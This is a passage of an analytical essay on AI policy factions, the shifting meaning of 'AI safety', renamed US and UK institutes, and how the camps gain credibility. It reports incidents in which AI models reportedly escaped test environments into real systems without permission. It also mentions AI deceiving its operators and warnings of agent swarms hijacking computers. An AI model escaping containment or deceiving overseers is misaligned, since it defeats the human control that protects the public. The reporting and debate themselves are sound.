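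They also find each camp's view of AI developers puzzling, given how it describes the problem. The ethics camp holds developers responsible for what they build, even though it thinks the problem is rooted in society, where change is hard. The safety camp describes a technical problem, which is the kind developers solve, but doubts that they can escape the pressure of competition.

They argue that the binary fails because these differences do not sort people neatly. Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether open-source models are dangerous, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. A person's answers may correlate with a camp, but many people hold combinations of views that match neither stereotype. The vocabulary is also misleading, because calling bias a "near-term" issue suggests that it will soon pass, and reserving "safety"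 for human extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety problem for the person arrested.

The two camps also agree that technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)*, the version published in October 2024, the same researchers apply their lesson to the conflict between accelerationists and more cautious people. They recommend "surprising validators", people who say openly when their opponents are right. They believe only a minority reject such bridge-building, but offer no count to support this.

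Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more specific about how the camps behave towards each other. They distinguish four patterns:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality or technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** the camps share conferences and committees but divide up the topics and talk past each other.
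- **Critical bridging:** they set out where they differ and work together on problems they share.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the divide between camps, but they see some value in confrontation, which can expose hidden assumptions and show how each community decides whose work is legitimate. The exchange of March 2023 revealed a disagreement about accountability that politeness might have hidden, but it also left each side more suspicious of the other.

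Some well-informed people fit no camp. FLI's pause letter cited a paper co-written by the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen on how current AI could worsen existential risks. She told Reuters that AI could aggravate dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence, and that important risks short of extinction get less attention. She shared the safety camp's concern with catastrophe and the ethics camp's concern with existing systems. The letter's signatories included Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about language models, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

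Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides the debate differently, into people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by present problems, and people motivated by business revenue or national security. The last group only partly overlaps with the accelerationists, because an official who wants faster AI for military reasons need not believe in free markets or care about e/acc.

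By 2026 AI had become an issue in American elections, and the older categories covered even fewer of the people involved. McQue's guide to the factions pictured the populist Steve Bannon alongside Gebru, Amodei and David Sacks. Gage's map, updated on 6 November 2026, has six factions. It keeps AI Safety and AI Ethics and calls the accelerationists' political wing the Tech Right. It adds AI Populists, MAGA Populists on the Republican side, and Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills but don't campaign.

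The AI Populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Their groups draw on workers in the AI industry, unions of teachers and professors, and Democratic donors, and they want to make the industry's political money "toxic". Their complaint about concentrated power resembles the ethics camp's, but they fight mainly through elections, where Gage found no spending by the ethics camp. A tracker of campaign money counted them with the safety camp as "pro-safety", but Gage objects that such labels "hide the factions".

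Conservative critics of AI are also hard to place. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their worries about an unaccountable elite and about AI's effects on families, children and local communities. Prominent critics such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox would limit children's access to chatbots or restrict the building of data centres. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that the group Humans First claims to speak for Donald Trump's supporters, but White House sources denied any alignment with it. Axios also reported that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance.

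Some organisations also span more than one camp. In March 2026 FLI announced a partnership with Florida's DeSantis administration on harm from AI companion apps, the kind of present harm its critics had accused it of ignoring. At OpenAI, president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the Tech Right's main political network, while chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development.

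The three camps still describe the debate among researchers and companies fairly well, because those people disagree about whether catastrophic risk is real, whether present harms should come first and whether delay does more harm than good. They describe voters and legislators poorly, since a senator, for example, may want fewer data centres and better protection for children without having any view on superintelligence.

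### Stopping development or keeping careful developers ahead

People in the safety camp agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic but disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants development to stop. He declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote in TIME that enforcing an international ban might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He reasons that nobody knows how to control a machine much smarter than people and that humanity may not survive its first failure, so the builder's intentions hardly matter.

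Anthropic's founders argued that others would build powerful AI whatever they did, so it was better to have careful developers in the lead. In their view, a leading company can study the most capable models, show competitors that safety measures are practical, and get governments to listen. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports binding rules for the leading labs.

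Each strategy has a serious weakness. A careful company has to keep up with careless ones to stay influential, which speeds up the race it set out to make safer. Jacob Coxon made this charge when he left Anthropic. The strategy is also very profitable, which makes it hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the company, to tell conviction from self-interest. A halt by only the cautious developers would leave the least cautious in the lead, so many governments would need to cooperate, including those of the United States and China, and inspectors would have to detect secret training.

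Some people have moved towards a position between the two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the petition that Pachocki signed, along with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Anthropic endorsed it and wrote that its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the need for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories want the means to slow down, but advocates of a halt would still have to persuade them to use those means now.

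Opponents often miss this division within the safety camp. Critics who accuse the camp of serving AI companies have evidence about Anthropic, but Yudkowsky would shut the company down. The remark about airstrikes that accelerationists quote is evidence of Yudkowsky's views, but it does not describe Anthropic, which is training ever more capable models.

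## The contest over what "AI safety" means

In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one too. Each needed staff, money and a list of risks to study, so researchers who could persuade officials that their subject was "safety" had a claim to jobs, funding and a place on that list. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the boundaries of a field help determine which risks come first, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what regulation follows. According to *What Is AI Safety?*, they also affect whose concerns are heard inside institutions.

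### From machinery to extinction and discrimination

Engineers defined safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. They call a system safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer varies between industries. Safety also depends on the setting, so an engineer would ask where people will use a machine, and what for, before calling it safe.

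Fearnley and Habli take this definition as a baseline and argue that "safety" in AI has undergone *concept creep*. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can creep horizontally, to cover new kinds of cases, or vertically, to cover milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that were neither repeated nor deliberate.

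Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has expanded horizontally to include two main new kinds of harm: existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates or false news that weakens democratic institutions. It has also expanded vertically, to include milder harms to mental wellbeing. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury such as trauma, but some researchers now want to test chatbots for their effects on users' moods. Concern for children and other vulnerable people also encourages this vertical expansion, because a chatbot that adapts to each user may affect most people mildly and a few badly.

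Fearnley and Habli defend calling extinction a new kind of harm, even though safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths, because existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. The evidence also differs, since engineers can study how known components fail but have no failure records for a superintelligence.

People also disagree about which meaning came first. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, wrote that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought they worked in separate fields. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had defined the problem first, and always broadly.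 If Albergotti is right, the ethics camp extended the safety camp's term to its own concerns, whereas Nelson's account implies that the safety camp is trying to claim a shared term for itself. Both may be partly right, because several communities used the term with little contact between them. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they compare general safety with AI safety as well as tracing change over time, so some of the creep they find may be a difference between communities.

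### What a wider meaning gains and loses

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider meaning, the first of which is more complete risk management. Assessments of AI often focus on technical parts such as training data and model design. A broader idea of safety gives assessors a reason to also study the people and institutions around a system, and to ask how one risk makes another worse.

The second benefit is that when "safety" can mean many things, developers have more reason to state in their *safety cases* which harms they considered, how far they reduced them and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago.

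The main drawback of broadening the term "AI safety" is conflict within the field. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Some researchers who work on safe AI object to including existential risk because they do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism. A vague term also makes it easier for developers to present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice known as "safetywashing".

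Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion of the term "AI safety" has done more good than harm. One benefit and one drawback they identify both come from the term's many meanings, which can push developers to specify theirs or help them avoid doing so. Which happens probably depends on whether a regulator or a customer insists on seeing the safety case.

### Two official definitions

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared two American documents with very different ideas of safety. The first, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was non-binding guidance that the White House published in 2022. The second, SB 1047, was a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

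| | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services | The largest AI models, chiefly those that cost more than $100 million to train |
| **Main harms** | Unintended harm to people and communities, including discrimination | Mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or something comparably grave |
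| **Expected source of harm** | Mostly ordinary use | Malicious users, or the model itself |
| **Developers' duties** | Consult affected people, limit the data used, test and monitor the system, allow independent evaluation | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, withhold it if the risk is unreasonable |
| **What counts as safe** | Acceptable risk in normal conditions | No unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if someone misuses the model |

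Wang counts discrimination as part of the Blueprint's idea of safety, although the Blueprint also covers it under a separate principle. He points out that a model could satisfy either definition and fail the other.

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital has consulted patients, restricted the data, and hired independent auditors, who found the summaries equally accurate for every group. The system meets the Blueprint's standard. But if the underlying model could also guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its developer had no plan to prevent this, the developer would fail SB 1047 however well the hospital behaved. Conversely, a cheap program that marks down women's job applications fails the Blueprint's standard, but SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

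The two documents differ partly because they assess different things. The Blueprint's standard applies to a system in a particular use, which is close to the engineers' approach, while SB 1047 applied to a model regardless of how it was used. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an assessor who considers only intended uses will miss other ways people could use it. But looking only for catastrophes would overlook harm to people such as job applicants. A government could adopt both standards.

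### One word for both camps

Wang argues that AI safety is a boundary object, and the best evidence comes from the autumn of 2023. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October, opens by listing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security among the possible results of irresponsible use. Two days later, governments, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The British government's discussion paper for the summit divided risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

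In London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang interprets this as Harris challenging the summit's emphasis on extinction and technical control, and asking whose safety was at stake.

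The camps used the word "safety" to build institutions, much as the collectors and biologists at Berkeley used their maps to work together. Albergotti reported that the first mandate of the US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Nelson told him that the British institute had tried to narrow safety to technical problems in future AI, and that Harris had kept the American meaning broad. But Fearnley and Habli quote an official overview of the British institute that counted "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination among its safety concerns. In both countries, researchers who studied bias could claim a place in the new institutions.

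Wang also sees a danger in the flexibility of the word "safety". American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are mostly about competition, but officials can also present them as a safety measure because they slow the spread of powerful AI. The rivalry itself may increase the risks from AI, and Wang argues that counting the policy as safety hides this trade-off.

In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned the ethics camp against adopting the word "safety". He granted that uniting the camps was clever politics but argued that it would narrow the remedies. Officials who treat an AI system as unsafe will audit it, evaluate it and require reports on it, but they are unlikely to ask whether a company should be collecting the data at all, or whether workers should have more power over the software that manages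 them.

Chen's precedent comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made violence within the law seem legitimate. Reformers then modernised the police, and the new procedures helped expand American prisons.

The analogy shows how a word might limit reform, but not that "AI safety" has done so. Chen would also need to show that campaigners could have won stronger remedies under another name. But he was right about the kind of remedy, since both institutes mainly test models and help develop methods and standards.

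Some people in the safety camp opposed the broad meaning for the opposite reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects that needed different names. He guessed that people who studied bias were widening the term "to kill anti-extinction efforts", though he offered no evidence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to name the problem they meant, such as deepfakes. One person at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee mentioned the political risk that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI".

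### From "safety" to "security"

The politics of AI safety changed in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at an AI summit in Paris, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within days the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported the worry that a narrow definition of safety might leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

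In the United States, outside researchers working with the government's AI institute received new instructions before the institute's name changed. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that had organised these researchers into a consortium. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent them a new agreement, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth.

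In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reported that the department had also adjusted its priorities. CAISI was to serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, develop guidelines for the *security* of AI systems, and help companies write voluntary standards.

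Safety and security overlap, but specialists distinguish them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, even when inputs, goals or conditions are uncertain. Security concerns deliberate attacks. Loss of control doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an AI system that deceives its operators behaves like an adversary, although its developers may have caused the problem by accident. A security institute can therefore plausibly treat loss of control as part of its work, whereas an unfair lending model is hard to describe as a security problem because there is no attacker.

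*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that much of what companies and lawmakers called AI safety was already closer to security. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. But AI companies write their own limits for their models and then check whether the models stay within them, which is how computer security works. Singhal compares this to locking a gun in a safe. The lock prevents unauthorised use, but people are safe from guns only if laws, training and social norms also govern the owners. He concedes that security measures can reduce real danger, but objects that a company can follow its own rules exactly and still expose people to a risk they never accepted.

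*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar complaint from a defence engineering perspective. It argues that AI developers have confused safety with "alignment", meaning that a model follows human intentions, and that this has let them avoid stricter military standards. If these critics are right, the British institute's new name describes much of the field's work more accurately than the old one did, but neither name ensures that anyone will judge how much risk the public should bear.

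### What the institutes do in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he disliked the word "artificial". The safety camp had long used "superintelligence" for a future technology that might escape human control. In official American documents, the term now covers AI in general and is meant as praise.

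This renaming changed the description of CAISSI's work very little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as a contact point for industry that promotes testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems". Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about a research partner, describes CAISI in the same words, except for the name and "AI" in place of "SI".

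Some of the safety camp's main subjects have also survived the changes. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported the October release of DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. NIST's recent items include advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, a notice about the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and joint work with the British institute. A researcher worried about catastrophic misuse would recognise much of this as safety work.

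When Kyle announced the British institute's new name, he said its work would not change. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. The project supports his statement as it applies to the safety camp's subjects, but not as it applies to bias, which the institute had previously listed among its concerns.

Evidence of real change is stronger in the United States, and much of it concerns independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a centre with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress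 findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI models had ceased. Some publication continued, because NIST's notice about GLM-5.3 came after Z.ai released the model on 14 August. The draft guide on uplift followed in November, but it covers testing methods, not how particular models performed.

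Some testing has moved to the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), whose title mentions innovation and security but not safety. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as "frontier" under the order's voluntary scheme. Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the agency's judgment.

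The effect of the names is hard to separate from the effect of the governments that chose them. The Trump administration opposed work on what it considered ideological bias and wanted closer cooperation with industry, and it could have pursued both aims under the old name. NIST had already dropped fairness from its agreement with partners three months before the institute became CAISI. So restoring the word "safety" to either institute's name would not by itself bring back its work on bias.

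## How the camps win credibility and attack that of their rivals

Legislators can rarely check claims that AI may kill everyone or that new rules would hand the industry to China. Each camp therefore gives outsiders reasons to trust its own people and distrust its rivals.

### Signatures and resignations

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, critics could no longer say that no serious scientist feared extinction from AI. The statement proposed no particular remedy, so people who wanted to stop AI development could sign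 it alongside people who were rapidly advancing it.

In October 2025, FLI, the group behind the pause letter, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the populist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Such a varied list suggests that the worry is not confined to one party, which a list of computer scientists could not show. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

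Opponents of the safety camp collect names too. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describing AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Yann LeCun called the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who disagree with him, so the prize can't settle the question.

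A resignation can persuade people who are not persuaded by a signature, because the person resigning gives up a job. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared their audiences with Jacob Coxon's. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although his argument was much the same and others had more senior positions.

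Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why Coxon drew a larger audience than Sharma. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon's audience was more receptive. Coxon may also have set off an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

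The best-known departure by a member of the ethics camp was Timnit Gebru's from Google in December 2020, after which more than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Whereas Coxon persuaded people by giving up a job to criticise his employer, Gebru lost hers in a dispute over a critical paper, which suggested to many readers that Google had something to hide.

### How the safety camp built a field

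Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the safety camp produces and spreads its ideas. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and identify four mechanisms that sustain it:

- **Online community-building:** members debate and publish on web forums such as LessWrong, and career advisers direct students towards jobs in the field.
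- **AI forecasting:** members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause disaster, which helps them decide what to work on.
- **Safety research:** researchers share papers on the same forums, often before or instead of formal peer review.
- **Prize competitions:** donors reward work on questions the community considers important. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI.

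The mechanisms reinforce one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, find a research topic on a forum, win a prize and take a job at an AI company, all while meeting mostly people who share the same premises. Ahmed and colleagues argue that because members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, outsiders need to understand its culture to evaluate its claims.

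Other fields also recruit students and reward work they like, and the ethics camp has its own conferences and donors. The safety camp is more open to criticism because outsiders review less of its work, so shared mistakes are harder to catch. It also worked quietly for years, partly because members feared that publicity would start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that this left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill. Working quietly also made later accusations of a hidden network easier to believe.

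### Surveys and forecasts

A survey can reach people who would never sign a letter. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the safety camp, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. But only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part. The dates they forecast also depended heavily on wording. The median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for machines being able to automate every occupation, though the two achievements are very similar.

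Skill at building AI does not guarantee skill at predicting its effects. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, many of whom now use AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine both skills in a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting short-term events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the specialists.

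In the tournament, the superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that score in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of progress, but it is little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

Forecasts from the three camps have had mixed results:

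| Camp | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong. The institute never built such a system |
| Safety | By early 2022 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected slower progress, had said 8 per cent |
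| Safety | In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within six months and nearly all of it within a year | Too early for the whole economy, but AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Ethics | In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not usefully advise someone facing a bear with a few sticks | AI models now give sensible advice. Their training goes beyond text, and people still dispute whether they understand it |
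| Ethics | In 2021 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned that fluent text would lead readers to see a mind behind it | Right. Many users have formed emotional attachments to chatbots |
| Accelerationist | In August 2025 David Sacks declared "doomer narratives" wrong because the leading models were close together and none was pulling away by improving itself | Partly right. Several companies still compete closely, but AI now does a growing share of AI research |

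Before about 2020 the safety camp expected rapid progress much too soon, but since then it has generally been right to expect it. The other camps make fewer forecasts with specific dates, partly because the ethics camp studies harm that already exists and the accelerationists promise abundance without a deadline. This protects them from embarrassing mistakes but gives outsiders less to judge them by.

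### People harmed

The ethics camp can support its claims with accounts from people who were harmed and from their families. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man in a shop's video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and barred its police from arresting people solely on the basis of a facial recognition match. In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a US Senate hearing about her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after a long attachment to a chatbot. Such cases prove that a harm can happen and make it hard to dismiss, but measuring how common it is requires statistics.

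No superintelligence has killed anyone, so the safety camp relies on incidents that resemble the early steps of its argument. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recalls two from that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and got into real computer systems without permission. Such incidents show that containment can fail, but not that the failures will grow into a catastrophe.

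Accelerationists speak for patients who would die waiting for AI to find a cure. Amodei, the best-known person to speak about that harm from experience, now wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer. The story makes it harder to accuse him of forgetting the harm delay can do.

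### Conflict of interest, regulatory capture and hype

Opponents of Amodei's essay looked first at what he had to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that even if Amodei was sincere, he should not decide how fast the industry moved.

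The safety camp makes the same charge against accelerationists, since investors in AI companies help pay for campaigns against regulation, and OpenAI has made it against safety campaigners. In 2025, during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that OpenAI used the documents to suggest that the group was a tool of Musk's and to demand details of all its donors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety nonprofit, replied in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that much of the safety community also criticises Musk's company xAI. He thought OpenAI wanted to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

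Almost everyone with inside knowledge of a leading AI company has money or a career at stake. Ignoring them all would leave the public with less information, so it makes more sense to check their claims against evidence they don't control.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Amodei's essay, Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability. Karpf also objected to letting the industry police itself, but he wants the government to regulate it and Sacks mostly does not. The safety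 camp sees a different kind of capture in the influence that technology investors such as Sacks have over the White House.

The text of a proposal offers some evidence about regulatory capture. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens Anthropic more than a start-up. A licensing system that covered every developer could burden start-ups more. Sacks prefers liability, but victims can sue a company only after the harm, which is no help against a danger that might kill everyone.

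A related charge is that warnings about AI risk are hype meant to sell products. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, arguing that warnings make the company look responsible and its product look powerful. The ethics camp has long argued something similar, and so have opponents of regulation, who describe safety fears as a trick by large technology companies. The theory explains warnings from a company's chief executive better than those from Hinton or Coxon, who gave up their jobs to speak.

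*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic later imposed a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Delays set a company back in a race, and advertising alone does not require them. But the wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. The episode therefore gives some evidence both that Anthropic's caution is more than advertising and that it is good for business.

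### Cultishness and lack of skill

Gyges (2026) makes the charge in the title, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, calls everyone outside Yudkowsky's circle a "smokescreen" for it, and concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026) describes salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science in the rationalist community, and asks why its former members deserve the public's trust on AI. Gebru and Émile Torres's theory of TESCREAL gives the ethics camp an academic version of the charge that also applies to accelerationists.

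Women have publicly reported sexual harassment in effective altruist and rationalist circles, and those reports matter whatever one thinks about AI. They also bear on whether such groups tolerate internal criticism. But Gyges's "smokescreen" charge would also have to apply to Hinton and Bengio, who had long careers in academic computer science before they warned of extinction. A more careful critic could use the findings of Ahmed and colleagues to argue that a community that trains, funds and reviews its own members may miss its errors, even if it is not a cult.

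Each camp also accuses the others of incompetence, but in different skills. Critics of Yudkowsky mention that he has no formal education beyond the eighth grade. People in the safety camp say that Bender, a linguist, underestimates what language models can do, and she complains that journalists treat programmers as authorities on society. Andreessen and other accelerationists think regulators don't understand the technology or the market. These criticisms can all be partly true, because judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe requires knowledge of both the models and the institutions that will use and restrain them.

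### September 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September combined most of these methods. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

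The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct". He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This admission mattered more than Coxon's huge audience because Hubinger was acknowledging a weakness in his own work while still employed there. His estimate of the chance of extinction deserves less weight, since it is a personal judgment rather than an experimental result. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

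Amodei had previously argued that a careful company could make others compete on safety. In his essay of 12 September, he wrote that AI progress had sped up since the summer and that companies had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He acknowledged that people had accused him of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Trent reports that Amodei also warned in the essay, more specifically, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Outsiders can check by September 2027 whether this has happened.

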